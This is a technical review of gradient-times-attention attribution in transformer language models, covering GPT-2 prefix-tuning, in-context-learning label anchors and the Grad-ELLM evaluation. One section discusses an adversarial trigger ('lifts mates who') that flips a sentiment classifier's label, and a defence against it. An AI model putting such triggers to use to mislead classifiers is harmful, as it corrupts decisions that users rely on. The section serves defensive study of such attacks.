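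Their only quantitative test compared the complete version with the positive one on 5,000 images, each joined to a picture of a zebra. When they removed the highest-scored regions first, the two versions performed about equally. When they removed the lowest-scored regions first, the complete version was clearly better because it removed the zebra first, which made the original object easier to recognise. This confirms that negative scores can identify opposing evidence, but every image in the test was built to contain some.

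The complete version can also get signs wrong when it multiplies matrices across layers. Suppose "acting" draws on "thin" in layer 2 with a product of −0.3, and the classification token draws on "acting" in layer 5 with a product of −0.2. Multiplying the two gives "thin" a positive contribution of 0.06. But the layer 2 gradient was negative and already includes the effects of the later layers, so the sign should not have flipped. The positive version avoids this error only by ignoring both links. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, also multiply signed products across the layers of an image classifier, but then keep only unusually high values, so their final maps do not identify opposing regions either.

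Cui and colleagues' argument is plausible for text but untested. A review with both praise and complaints resembles their two-object pictures, and a two-class sentiment model has only one rival class, so the problem that comes with 999 rival classes should not arise. But "not" reverses the meaning of "good", while two pictures side by side don't alter each other's meaning. Barkan and colleagues did use text, and their comparison favoured the positive part, although they averaged the products instead of multiplying them across layers. A sign-violation test on a text transformer, with the difference between two class scores as the decision function, would be more informative than either study, but Liu and colleagues tested transformers only on questions about images.

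## Adapting the score to a model that generates its label

Serrano and Smith differentiated a formula that assumes a final layer with a handful of classes. An autoregressive language model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position of the input, so to compute gradient-times-attention scores, one must first choose which of these numbers to differentiate. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues for making this choice explicit, because two explanations of the same output may be about different quantities, such as a raw score, a probability or a loss.

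Yang and Liu made the choice for GPT2-medium, a language model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads each. They use prefix-tuning, which trains only a short series of vectors placed before the input and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged. In Appendix F.2.1 of their paper, they adapt the product of attention and gradient to this model to test whether a better prefix makes it ignore words an attacker has inserted.

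### One decision function per position

For film reviews, the fixed question after the text is "is this review negative or positive?", and the output position is that of the separator that follows it. Call this position n, and let zᵢₖ be the raw score that the model gives at position i to vocabulary token k. At the output position, Yang and Liu use

dₙ = exp(maxₖ zₙₖ) / Σₖ exp(zₙₖ)

where k runs over the label tokens only. Apart from that restriction, this is Serrano and Smith's formula. If "positive" has a raw score of 5 and "negative" has 3, dₙ is 0.88. It would still be 0.88 if "the" had a score of 6, although "the" would then be the model's most likely next word.

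At the earlier positions, the model has no label to predict. The decision function there is the probability of the token that actually comes next in the input:

dᵢ = exp(zᵢₜ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ)

Here t is the actual next token, and k runs over the whole vocabulary. In the review "thin plot, superb acting", for example, the position of "superb" contributes the probability the model gave to "acting".

Yang and Liu add up all these functions, d = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, and differentiate the total with respect to every attention weight in the final layer. They then multiply each weight by its derivative, which gives aᵢⱼ × ∂d/∂aᵢⱼ for the attention weight from position i to position j. They average these products over the 16 heads to get a table with one row for each position i and one column for each position j, then rescale each row.

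Yang and Liu's paper is unclear about whether W, the matrix that turns the final vector at a position into one number per vocabulary token, outputs probabilities or raw scores. They describe its output as a probability vector, but their formula exponentiates those numbers as if they were raw scores. Taken literally, this would apply a softmax twice. With two labels, dₙ could then never exceed 0.73, and the order of the tokens could change unless the two labels together had nearly all the probability. The more natural reading is that W gives raw scores, as GPT-2's output layer normally does. Their released code would show which version they computed.

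### Why the sum keeps the rows separate

Adding up unrelated predictions looks like a mistake, since the probability of "acting" after "superb" has little to do with the label. In the final layer, however, the predictions don't interfere with one another. An attention weight in row i changes only the vector at position i, and no later layer passes information between positions. The weight therefore affects dᵢ and none of the other terms, so

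∂d/∂aᵢⱼ = ∂dᵢ/∂aᵢⱼ

Summing the predictions lets one backward pass give each row the gradient of its own prediction. Without the sum, a text of 50 tokens would need 50 backward passes.

This doesn't work in lower layers, where later positions can still draw on the vector at position i. A weight in row i then affects dᵢ and potentially every later term, and the gradient of the sum adds these effects together. Suppose that in layer 10, the weight with which "acting" draws on "superb" has a gradient of 0.3 for the label and a total gradient of −0.4 for the next-word predictions. The gradient of the sum is −0.1, so "superb" seems to count against a label that it supports. The last row is the only exception, because no position comes after the output position, so the weights in its row affect only dₙ in every layer. Differentiating dₙ alone gives label scores for the other rows of lower layers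 and also takes one backward pass.

The same argument shows that only the last row of Yang and Liu's table is about the classification. The row for "superb" ranks the tokens up to that point by how much they helped the model predict "acting", and the final-layer weights in that row have no effect on the label. A word with high scores in many rows may be useful for predicting English text without having influenced the classification.

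Wang and colleagues handle both the layers and the decision function differently. They study prompts in which a few labelled examples come before the text to classify, and they compute a table of products for every layer, using only the loss for the final label. As a result, every row of the last layer's table must be zero except the output position's. They report that the flow of information from the example texts to their label words weakens in the deeper layers, while the flow from those label words to the output position becomes dominant. The architecture guarantees this result in the last layer, so it is an empirical finding only for the layers below.

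It also suggests that a final-layer score may miss attention in earlier layers that affects the prediction. When Wang and colleagues blocked attention from the examples' label words to the preceding text in the first five layers, the model's predictions changed considerably. Blocking it in the last five layers had little effect, because the label words' representations already contained the relevant information from that text.

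Something similar could happen with the film reviews. The question contains the words "negative" and "positive" and comes after the review, so attention in the lower layers can move evidence from the review into the vectors at those two words. The highest score in the last row might then fall on "positive" in the question, while the words of the review that led to the decision score close to zero. The question is the same for every input, so a ranking with its words at the top would explain very little.

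### What rescaling does to a row

The products in a row can be negative and their total can be anything, which makes them awkward to display as a shaded map. Yang and Liu therefore subtract the row's minimum from every entry and divide by the sum of the results. Here is the whole calculation for an invented last row with three tokens and two heads:

| | fun | slow | superb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1: attention weight | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
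| Head 1: gradient | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Head 1: product | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Head 2: attention weight | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Head 2: gradient | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Head 2: product | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Average product | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| After subtracting the minimum | 0.03 | 0 | 0.06 |
| After dividing by the sum | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

Rescaling never changes the order within a row, because it subtracts the same number from every entry and then divides them all by the same positive number. Averaging over heads can change the order. Head 1 ranks "fun" first and head 2 ranks it last, while the average puts it in the middle. The averaged order describes the whole layer, so it isn't wrong if it doesn't match the order in any single head.

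Rescaling removes the signs. "Slow" counted against the prediction, but its final score of 0 makes it look irrelevant. The lowest entry in a row always becomes 0, even when that word has the strongest influence in the row. A word with no influence gets a positive score whenever another word in the row has a negative product.

The ratios between scores change too. The product for "superb" was 2.5 times that for "fun", but its final score is only twice as large. A single strongly negative product can make the remaining scores almost equal. If the row also contained "not" with an average product of −1, the final scores would be 0.33 for "fun", 0.32 for "slow", 0.34 for "superb" and 0 for "not".

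Very different rows can also end up identical:

| Average products | What they indicate | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, −0.01, 0.05 | mixed evidence | 0.33, 0, 0.67 |
| 0.04, 0.01, 0.07 | every token supports the prediction | 0.33, 0, 0.67 |
| −0.04, −0.07, −0.01 | every token opposes it | 0.33, 0, 0.67 |
| 0.0002, −0.0001, 0.0005 | hardly any effect | 0.33, 0, 0.67 |

The scores of one row therefore can't be compared with those of another. This matters most for the earlier rows, because the probability of a particular next word is often tiny, and so are its gradients. If the model gave "acting" a probability of 0.0001, the products in that row are probably close to zero, but after rescaling they look as large as those in the last row. Scores in the last rows of two different texts can't be compared either, so a word that scores 0.67 in one text didn't necessarily influence its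 label more than a word that scores 0.33 in the other.

Rescaling does make it easier to compare where the scores fall in different texts, as long as readers don't treat the shading as an amount. With two labels, dividing by the row's sum cancels the tiny slope that all tokens share when a model is nearly certain, so confident and hesitant predictions produce maps of similar strength.

An implementation also has to specify which entries belong to a row. Each position has an attention weight of zero on all later tokens, so their products are zero. If the calculation includes these zeros, a later token in the example would get a score of 0.1, even though the position cannot attend to it. A row with a single entry, such as the first row when the prefix is left out, gives zero divided by zero and has to be handled separately.

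### Labels only or the whole vocabulary

Yang and Liu could have used the label's probability among all tokens in the vocabulary at the output position, as they did at the other positions. The two options rank tokens differently when some tokens mainly make the model more likely to generate a label next.

Let q be the probability of "positive" among the labels only, p its probability among all tokens, and M the total probability of the labels in the full vocabulary. Then p = qM, and the rule for differentiating a product gives

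product for p = M × (product for q) + q × (product for M)

The term with q reflects the choice between labels, and the term with M reflects whether the model writes a label at all. Suppose q is 0.8 and M is 0.5. "Superb" has a product of 0.10 for q and zero for M, and the separator has a product of zero for q and 0.20 for M. With the full vocabulary, the separator ranks first because it scores 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16, while "superb" scores 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. With the labels only, "superb" ranks first and the separator scores zero.

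The restricted version is clearly better for explaining why the model chose "positive" over "negative". After successful training, the two versions should differ little, because M is close to 1 and hardly responds to small changes. The difference matters more when the model has not been trained on the task and is only prompted to answer with a label. M is then worth reporting too, since dₙ can be 0.99 even when the model is very unlikely to write either label.

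Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, describe a more general version of this problem. Predicting a word involves its part of speech, tense, number and meaning, so an explanation of the word's overall score mixes the evidence for all of these. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient scores mostly pointed to "from", which explains the "-ing" form. When Yin and Neubig instead explained why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", "dog" stood out. When the alternative was "walking", "stop" stood out.

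They tested this on sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammatical form, as "teenagers" determines "themselves" instead of "herself". In GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, explanations of why the model predicted one word instead of another identified the determining word better than explanations of one word alone, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage was usually greater when the determining word was further from the prediction. This matters for classification by generated label, because the question and the separator always come between the review and the label. However, the test measures agreement with grammatical rules, which is not quite the same as faithfulness, and it did not include gradient times attention.

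### Probability, raw score or loss

The label-only probability is still just one of several reasonable choices. With two labels, let z⁺ be the raw score of the predicted label and z⁻ that of the other, and write ∂z⁺ and ∂z⁻ for their gradients with respect to the same attention weight. The options are:

| Decision function | Gradient | Order of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only probability q | q(1 − q)(∂z⁺ − ∂z⁻) | strongest support first |
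| Log-probability, log q | (1 − q)(∂z⁺ − ∂z⁻) | the same |
| Difference in raw scores, z⁺ − z⁻ | ∂z⁺ − ∂z⁻ | the same |
| Loss, −log q | −(1 − q)(∂z⁺ − ∂z⁻) | reversed |
| Raw score z⁺ alone | ∂z⁺ | can differ |
| Full-vocabulary probability p | p(∂z⁺ − average over the vocabulary) | can differ |

The average in the bottom row weights each token by its probability. Under this formula, attention to a word makes a label more probable only if it raises the label's raw score by more than the average. *ECSEL* (2026), which presents a method for building explainable classifiers, derives the same formula for input features.

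The top three options differ only by a positive factor that all tokens share, so they rank the tokens in the same order and give the same numbers after Yang and Liu's rescaling. For a two-label task, the choice between them doesn't affect the map, apart from rounding errors when the probability is very close to 1.

Using the loss is riskier, even though training software differentiates it by default. It flips the sign of every product, so the same rescaling gives "fun" 0.33, "slow" 0.67 and "superb" 0, which makes the word that most strongly supports the label seem irrelevant. Reversing the signs before rescaling fixes this. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by taking absolute values.

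Ranking tokens by their effect on the predicted label's raw score ignores their effect on the other label. Suppose the model predicts "positive", and attention to the question mark adds 3 to the raw scores of both labels, while attention to "superb" adds 2 to the score of "positive" only. The raw score of "positive" ranks the question mark first, although the question mark does not change the gap between the labels. Using the difference in raw scores gives the question mark 0 and "superb" 2. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this kind of difference for several autoregressive models, including three sizes of GPT-2, and divides it among the input tokens without using gradients of attention weights.

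Experiments on image classifiers show that the choice can matter a great deal. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated a study that compared gradients of a class's raw score with gradients of its probability. They used a bird classifier and pictures for which it assigned substantial probability to at least two species. With GradCAM, a method that weights a network's internal activations by gradients, they kept only the regions that supported one species and blurred the rest. For the runner-up species, the average probability relative to the favourite rose from 0.29 to 0.46 when they chose regions by raw score, and to 0.76 when they chose them by probability. For the favourite, the corresponding figure rose from 0.71 to 0.75 and 0.86, respectively.

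With three or more labels, the gradient of the probability compares the predicted label with a weighted average of its rivals, in which the most likely rival counts most. A difference in raw scores compares it with one particular rival, so the two can rank tokens differently. The difference is the better choice for specific questions, such as why the model labeled a news article business instead of world affairs. The probability is suited to explaining why the model chose business at all, but its gradient can miss a token that lowered an unlikely rival's score, as the "merger" example showed.

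Labels can also be more than one token long. For the label "Abbreviation", Wang and colleagues used only the first token. This works as long as no two labels start with the same token. Otherwise the model needs more than one generation step to decide between them, and Huang and Chan note that scores that combine gradient and attention then require a separate calculation at each step.

### When the predicted label changes

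The maximum in Yang and Liu's formula selects the label the model predicts for the current input. This causes no difficulty for a single text, but it complicates comparisons between versions of a text. In one example from their trigger study, the prediction is "negative" for the original review, "positive" after the attack, and "negative" again with the improved prefix. The decision function therefore represents "negative" in two of the three maps and "positive" in the other.

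A word that pushes the model towards "positive" will tend to rank high in the map for the attacked review. It will tend to rank low in the map with the improved prefix, even if it pushes towards "positive" just as strongly as before and other words now outweigh it. Rescaling may then turn its score into 0, which is also the desired score for a word that the model had learned to ignore. A fall in a word's score can thus mean that the word lost its influence or only that it pushes towards a label the model no longer generates.

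Fixing the labels in advance avoids this. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how changes inside a language model affect its preference between two answers. They choose the two answer tokens before making any change and use the difference in their raw scores throughout, partly because taking the maximum over rival tokens could introduce abrupt changes of its own. For the film reviews, the equivalent would be the raw score of "negative" minus that of "positive" in all three maps, without subtracting the minimum. A trigger word that still favoured "positive" would then have a negative score in every map, and one the model ignored would score near zero.

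### The claim of a more reliable order

Yang and Liu justify the product by citing Serrano and Smith for the claim that it ranks tokens by importance more reliably than attention weights do. Serrano and Smith showed that the product often beats attention, but they did not claim that it is reliable in general. They introduced it "merely as an alternative ordering method" and explicitly did not claim that it is optimal.

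They also worked with models very different from GPT2-medium. Each had a single set of attention weights in its last attention layer, with only a linear layer between that and the decision. GPT2-medium has 16 heads in its final layer, followed by a nonlinear network and layer normalisation.

The connection that bypasses attention may be an even more important difference. In Serrano and Smith's models, all the information used in the decision had to pass through the final attention layer, but in GPT2-medium the vector at the output position may already contain the answer when it reaches the last of the 24 layers. A simple check is to set the whole last row of final-layer attention weights to zero in every head. If the label stays the same and its probability hardly changes, the ranking describes a part of the computation that had little effect on the output.

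Some of the original argument still applies. Restricting the softmax to the labels limits the outcomes to a small set again, so a decision flip is still informative at the output position. It is much less informative in the earlier rows, where every token in the vocabulary is a possible outcome. The algebra also still holds, because in each head of GPT-2 the product of gradient and attention reflects the value vectors, which attention alone leaves out.

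The algebra justifies using the gradient-times-attention product in GPT-2 better than the citation does, but it guarantees only a first-order estimate for one layer. Liu and colleagues also found poor rank correlations for the product on two transformers, which casts doubt on the assumption that its token order is more reliable, although their result may not hold for GPT-2.

Many newer language models are mixture-of-experts models, which would add a further source of error. In these models, some layers each contain many small networks, called experts, and select a few of them for each token. A change in one layer can cause later layers to select different experts, making the output jump in a way that a gradient cannot predict. Xu and colleagues replaced experts in two such models and predicted the effect on the preferred answer from derivatives at five points along the change. The average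 error was 0.055 raw-score units for Qwen3.6 and 0.122 for Gemma 4. When they forced the later layers to keep their original experts, the errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014, although the effects themselves kept more than 90% of their size on average. They changed experts rather than attention weights, but setting an attention weight to zero also changes the input to every expert layer above it.

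## What the rankings have been used to show

Some papers use gradient-times-attention rankings to describe what happens inside a language model, without testing the rankings themselves. Yang and Liu used them to explain how a defence against hostile inputs works, and Wang and colleagues used them to trace how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Only Wang and colleagues then intervened in the model to check their description.

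### Trigger words and the added prefix

A trigger is a short, fixed string of words that an attacker puts in front of an input to make a classifier mislabel it. In Yang and Liu's example, GPT-2 correctly labels the review "It's just filler." as negative, but labels it positive when "lifts mates who" is added to the front.

Prefix-tuning is efficient because it trains only a few vectors, but it leaves the classifier easy to attack. The usual defences lose much of that efficiency because they retrain the model's word vectors, maintain a separate attack detector or take much longer to train.

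Yang and Liu instead add a second prefix while the model is in use. They first record the model's activations at the output position for training texts it classified correctly, then use principal component analysis to find a few directions that describe most of the variation. When a new batch of texts arrives, they train an extra prefix to bring the activations at the output position closer to that pattern, and add this prefix to the original one. They report much better accuracy under attack and little change on clean text.

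Those accuracy figures are the evidence that the defence works, and they don't depend on the rankings. Yang and Liu also use the rankings to argue that the defence works because the model learns to ignore the trigger. If so, the trigger words should rank lower once the extra prefix is added.

### Two measures based on rank

Yang and Liu measure this over a whole test set with two averages of relative ranks. A token's relative rank is its place in the ranking, counted from the bottom, as a percentage of the number of tokens ranked. The top token has 100%, and the fifth from the bottom of 20 has 25%. Using ranks is sensible because Yang and Liu's rescaling preserves the order of the tokens but not the sizes of their scores.

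The degree of distraction is the relative rank of the highest-ranking trigger word, averaged over positions and texts. Recognition of the essential token is the relative rank, in the attacked text, of the token that ranked highest in the clean text. A successful defence should lower the first measure and raise the second.

| Prefix | Degree of distraction | Recognition of the essential token |
|---|---|---|
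| Standard | 67.67% | 48.05% |
| With added prefix on all 24 layers | 62.06% | 34.60% |
| With added prefix on the bottom 3 layers | 61.68% | 71.63% |

Both versions of the added prefix lower the degree of distraction by about 6 points, but they move the second measure in opposite directions. With the prefix on all 24 layers, the essential token ranks lower than with no defence, possibly because this version also changes the prefix vectors in the final layer, where Yang and Liu compute the scores. The prefix may then correct the label directly, without making the model rely more on the essential token.

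The degree of distraction is hard to interpret even for the undefended model. If three words were ranked at random, their top relative rank would average about 75%, because three random points divide a line into four parts of equal average length. The trigger words scored 67.67%, which is below chance, in a model they had supposedly distracted. The added prefix lowered their score further. On the second measure, one randomly ranked token would average about 50%, close to the undefended model's 48.05%.

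The most likely explanation is that both measures average over all positions, all but one of which predict the next word of the input rather than the label. For example, the prediction of the word after "just" in a review probably depends more on nearby words than on a trigger at the start. The trigger could therefore rank first at the position that predicts the label and still have a low average score.

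A rough calculation shows that the output position has little effect on the average. A 20-word review has about 31 positions, including three trigger words, the seven tokens of the fixed question and the separator. Even if the best-placed trigger word fell from first place to third from last at the output position, the average would fall by only about 3 points. In reviews of this length, at least half of a 6-point fall would therefore have to come from positions that predict ordinary words. Yang and Liu train the added prefix to correct activations at the output position, so changes elsewhere are side effects. Reporting the two measures for the output position alone would be much more informative.

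Recognition of the essential token is also a circular measure, because the essential token is chosen using the same score. If the score wrongly ranks a full stop first on the clean text, a defence does well by keeping the full stop near the top. The 71.63% for the bottom-3 prefix suggests that this prefix brings the rankings closer to those for clean text, but it doesn't show that the model has recovered the word that justified the label.

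### Indices in place of ranks

Another problem with the printed formula is that it uses `argsort` to obtain the ranks. In PyTorch and NumPy, `argsort` returns the indices that would sort a list's elements, not their ranks.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. Counting from the lowest, their ranks are 2, 3 and 1. Argsort instead lists the tokens' positions in order from lowest score to highest, which gives 3, 1 and 2. Anyone who reads this output as ranks will think the second token has the lowest score, when it has the highest.

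The error would be serious here because the trigger always comes first. The first three numbers that argsort returns are the positions of the three lowest-scoring tokens. Reading them as the ranks of the trigger words would measure how far into the text the least important tokens are, which has nothing to do with distraction. Comparing the result with chance can't reveal the mistake, because random scores give about 75% with or without it.

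Applying argsort twice gives the correct ranks, and Yang and Liu may have done this in practice. Anyone who wants to rely on the two measures should check their released code first.

### Label words as anchors

Wang and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. For instance, the prompt may contain one review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then a new review followed by "Sentiment:". In this prompt, Wang and colleagues call "Positive" and "Negative" the label words.

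They computed absolute gradient-times-attention scores in every layer of GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of reviews, the type of a question, the topic of news articles and the emotion in dialogues. For each layer, they averaged the scores over three groups of links:

- from earlier tokens to the label words;
- from the label words to the final position, where the model predicts the answer;
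- between all other pairs of tokens.

Links into the label words scored high in the early layers, links to the final position dominated in the deep layers, and both usually scored higher than other links. Wang and colleagues inferred that label words act as "anchors" that collect information from the examples and then supply it for the prediction.

The plot shows the three averages relative to one another, so a group's share can shrink just because another group's scores grow. The scores also ignore direction, so a strong link from "Positive" to the final position could mean that the example favours that label or counts against it. The pattern shows where to look for an effect but isn't enough to establish one.

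### Blocking the flow

Wang and colleagues tested the collecting step with the experiment mentioned earlier, in which they blocked attention from the label words to the preceding text in GPT2-XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They measured how often the model kept its predicted label and how much its five most likely next words overlapped with the original five. Blocking attention mattered in the first five layers but had little effect in the last five.

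The difference between early and late layers is partly due to the architecture, because no later layer can use information gathered at the label words in the last layer. The control experiment is better evidence that the label words have a special role. When Wang and colleagues cut the same kind of links for randomly chosen other words, the effect was small even in the early layers.

It is less clear what the label words collect in those layers. In one news example, blocking the first five layers left the predicted label as "World", but the model's five most likely next tokens changed from "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human" to a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". The model still ranked "World" above the other labels but apparently no longer predicted that a label would come next. Blocking may therefore have removed information about the prompt's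 format as well as the examples' meaning.

The main evidence for the second step, in which the final position draws on the label words, is a correlation. In the deep layers, the label word that received more attention from the final position tended to match the predicted label. The area under the ROC curve was close to 0.8, where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. But the same correlation could appear if the model had already computed its prediction by some other route and the attention only reflected it.

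Wang and colleagues found better support in a compression experiment. They kept the internal vectors of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:", discarded everything else in the examples, and measured how often the model gave the same label as with the full prompt.

| What remains of the examples | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors of label and formatting words | 79% | 89% |
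| Vectors of formatting words and random other words, best of 20 draws | 58% | 71% |
| Only the text of label and formatting words | 51% | 53% |

The vectors at the label words therefore carry much of the information the model needs from the examples, far more than the label words do as plain text. The formatting words are also necessary, since without them the model favoured common words such as "the" over the labels.

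Wang and colleagues also trained a separate multiplier for the attention from the final position to each label word, in every head and layer. The multipliers raised GPT2-XL's average accuracy from 51.9% to 68.6%. This shows that changing this attention can change predictions. But the multipliers were trained on four extra labelled examples per class, and training can create a dependence on this attention that the original model didn't have.

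GPT2-XL's starting accuracy on the dialogues was only 15%, with four emotions to choose from. This is a concern in itself, because the scores on that task describe a model that had barely learned anything from its examples. Wang and colleagues also repeated the blocking and correlation experiments with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B", to see whether their findings extend to labels unrelated in meaning to the classes. GPT2-XL and GPT-J did about as well as random guessing with these labels, so the researchers used LLaMA-33B, a larger model that had clearly learned the task, reaching 83% on film reviews, and they found similar results.

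These interventions support a claim about groups of links, and that claim can be right even if many individual scores are wrong. Averaging over many links and 1,000 test texts removes a lot of random error, though not errors that always favour the same kind of token. The experiments therefore don't show that the score can correctly rank the words of a single review.

### Several examples at once

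Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, applied the same score to LLaMA-7B and then tested what it suggested. In their main task, the model sees strings of letters, each followed by 0 if it has fewer than six characters and by 1 otherwise, and has to infer the rule. In a middle layer, links from the example answers to the final position scored highest.

They then copied the internal vectors at those answers into a second run of the model, in which the examples had random answers. This technique, called activation patching, tests whether the copied vectors carry the information the model needs. Patching the middle layers restored much of the lost accuracy, and patching more examples restored more. In the version of the task with strings of only "a" and "b", the patched model was right 66% of the time, compared with 78% for a normal run and 50% for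 guessing.

Copying only the vector at the final position worked much less well, although it was enough for naming a country's capital. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rule that takes several examples to establish is spread over all the answers. They state that patching the answers worked better for every such rule they tested, but in their table, when the rule was whether a digit is at least 5, a final-position vector averaged over many prompts gave 62% accuracy, compared with 60% for patching the answers.

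*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) also concludes that knowledge of the task isn't stored in one place. The paper distinguishes between what a researcher can decode from an internal vector and what the model uses, and finds that changing the vector at a single position doesn't change which task the model performs. The distinction also applies to Wang and colleagues' compression experiment, which is informative because it measures the model's own predictions instead of training a separate program to read the vectors.

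### Links between the examples

The blocking experiment shows that the route through the label words matters, but not that it is sufficient. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested whether it is in Gemma-2, with tasks such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. They kept the links from each example's input to its answer, from the answers to the final position, and from the new input to the final position, and cut nearly all the others.

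To cut a link, they replaced the keys and values it carries with those from a prompt of random words in the same format. This removes the examples' content but keeps the format, so it avoids the ambiguity in Wang and colleagues' blocking experiment.

The 2-billion-parameter model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks when only the basic route was intact, but less than 60% on the other two, capitalising words and naming capitals. When the prompt had ten examples, accuracy rose to at least 90% of normal on all five tasks after links were restored between the examples, either from one input to the next or from one answer to the next. Bakalova and colleagues found that these links mostly operate in the lower half of the network, before the final position gathers the results.

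On some tasks, later examples draw on earlier ones, so the anchor account omits an important step. Wang and colleagues' three averages were unlikely to reveal this because they group links between the inputs of different examples with all the remaining pairs, where thousands of unimportant links can obscure a few important ones. But none of the five tasks in this study was text classification, so the basic route may be closer to sufficient in Wang and colleagues' setting.

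### What a label word stores

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) examined what the label words contain in classification tasks. They gave three models (3 to 4 billion parameters) up to twelve example sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". They then compared pairs of prompts that differed in only one respect, and copied internal activations from one prompt to the other.

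Researchers found that each label word stores both the label itself, which later layers read through the value vectors, and the class of the sentence before it, which later layers read through the keys. When the model reaches a new sentence, attention heads in the upper layers attend to label words whose stored class matches the new sentence's and copy their labels.

In one experiment, Gao and Gao replaced an example sentence with one of the opposite class but kept the original label. This lowered the log-probability of the correct label, relative to the other label, by 2.87. Copying only the keys at the label words in layers 21–29 reproduced 2.35 of that fall. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length changed the relative log-probability by 0.08, so the model was using little about the sentence besides its class.

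These results broadly confirm that label words act as anchors, but they place the collecting step later than Wang and colleagues' experiment might suggest. About twenty attention heads in layers 10–23 write the class into the label words. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the stored class affected the answer through layers 7–20 and hardly at all through layers 0–6. Blocking GPT2-XL's first five layers may therefore have had a large effect partly because it removed information about the format, although the models are too different to be sure.

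Gao and Gao also found about two dozen heads that push against the most recently seen label. Without these heads, the preference for the correct label nearly triples, but the model becomes biased towards the latest label. An absolute gradient-times-attention score counts both this opposition and the support from other heads as importance. Wang and colleagues' map could therefore show strong links from a label word to the final position without showing that some of them work against that label.

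### An intervention for the trigger study

Similar experiments could test Yang and Liu's claim that their added prefix makes the model ignore the trigger. The prefix could restore the correct label in at least two ways. It could weaken the trigger's influence, or leave that influence intact and outweigh it. We can't tell from the label alone which of these happened.

In an invented example, the margin is the raw score for "positive" minus the raw score for "negative". A bad review has a margin of −2, and a trigger adds 4, so the model wrongly predicts "positive" with a margin of 2. Adding one prefix reduces the trigger's contribution from 4 to 0.5. A different prefix leaves the trigger's contribution at 4 but contributes −3.5 itself. With either prefix, the margin is −1.5 and the model correctly predicts "negative".

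To tell them apart, one could keep the added prefix fixed and replace the trigger with three neutral words. The margin would fall from −1.5 to −2 in the first case and to −5.5 in the second, because there the prefix would still be compensating for the missing trigger. The prefix must stay fixed because Yang and Liu's method would otherwise train a new one for the changed text. Replacing the trigger is better than deleting it because every later word keeps its position.

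## Tests on decoder-only language models

Nearly all large language models now in use are decoder-only transformers, which are autoregressive models like GPT-2 with no separate encoder. The most direct test of attention-gradient scores on such models is from January 2026, when Huang and Chan introduced the Grad-ELLM score and a new way to compare it with other methods. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are trained to follow instructions in general rather than to do one particular task. The models answered "Positive" or "Negative" for 2,000 film reviews from IMDB and 2,000 single sentences from SST2. In a third classification task, BoolQ, they answered yes/no questions, each about a paragraph. Two other tasks had longer, open-ended answers.

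### The product inside Grad-ELLM

At each generation step, Grad-ELLM explains the raw score *l* of the next token. In each layer it uses, the score for input token i is

max(0, λᵢvᵢ · ∂l/∂o)

where o is the attention output at the position that predicts the next token, vᵢ is the token's value vector and λᵢ is a weight. If λᵢ is the attention weight, this is the gradient-times-attention score with negative values set to zero. A label that is one token long needs only one step, so the calculation then resembles the last row of Yang and Liu's table.

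By default, however, Huang and Chan replace the attention weight with a "loosened" one. They rescale the raw query-key match scores so that the best match gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, while softmax would turn them into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loosened weights raise the scores of tokens that resemble the attended ones but receive little attention. But the score no longer estimates the effect of erasing an attention weight, since a token can have a loosened weight of 0.5 and contribute almost nothing to the layer's output. Huang and Chan also tested a version with ordinary attention weights, which is the version relevant to the original product.

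Grad-ELLM adds up the scores over 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers. For each model and dataset, the Grad-ELLM paper uses whichever number did best on the same measures it then uses to compare methods. This gives Grad-ELLM an advantage, because most of the other methods ran with default settings.

### How much text a test keeps

Huang and Chan's main measures build on a test that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024. The test uses each token's score as a probability, rather than removing a fixed number of top-ranked tokens. To test sufficiency, it keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, sets the vectors of the other tokens to zero, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. To test comprehensiveness, it removes each token with that probability instead. If the scoring method is good, the output should change very little in the first test and a lot in the second.

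The sufficiency test tends to favor methods with larger scores because they keep more text. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps three words on average and the second keeps 0.3, so the first will almost certainly look more faithful.

On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, Grad-ELLM 62, integrated gradients 18 and attention 17. On the original sufficiency measure, random scores got 0.132, just below Grad-ELLM at 0.138 and well above integrated gradients at 0.089 and attention at 0.052.

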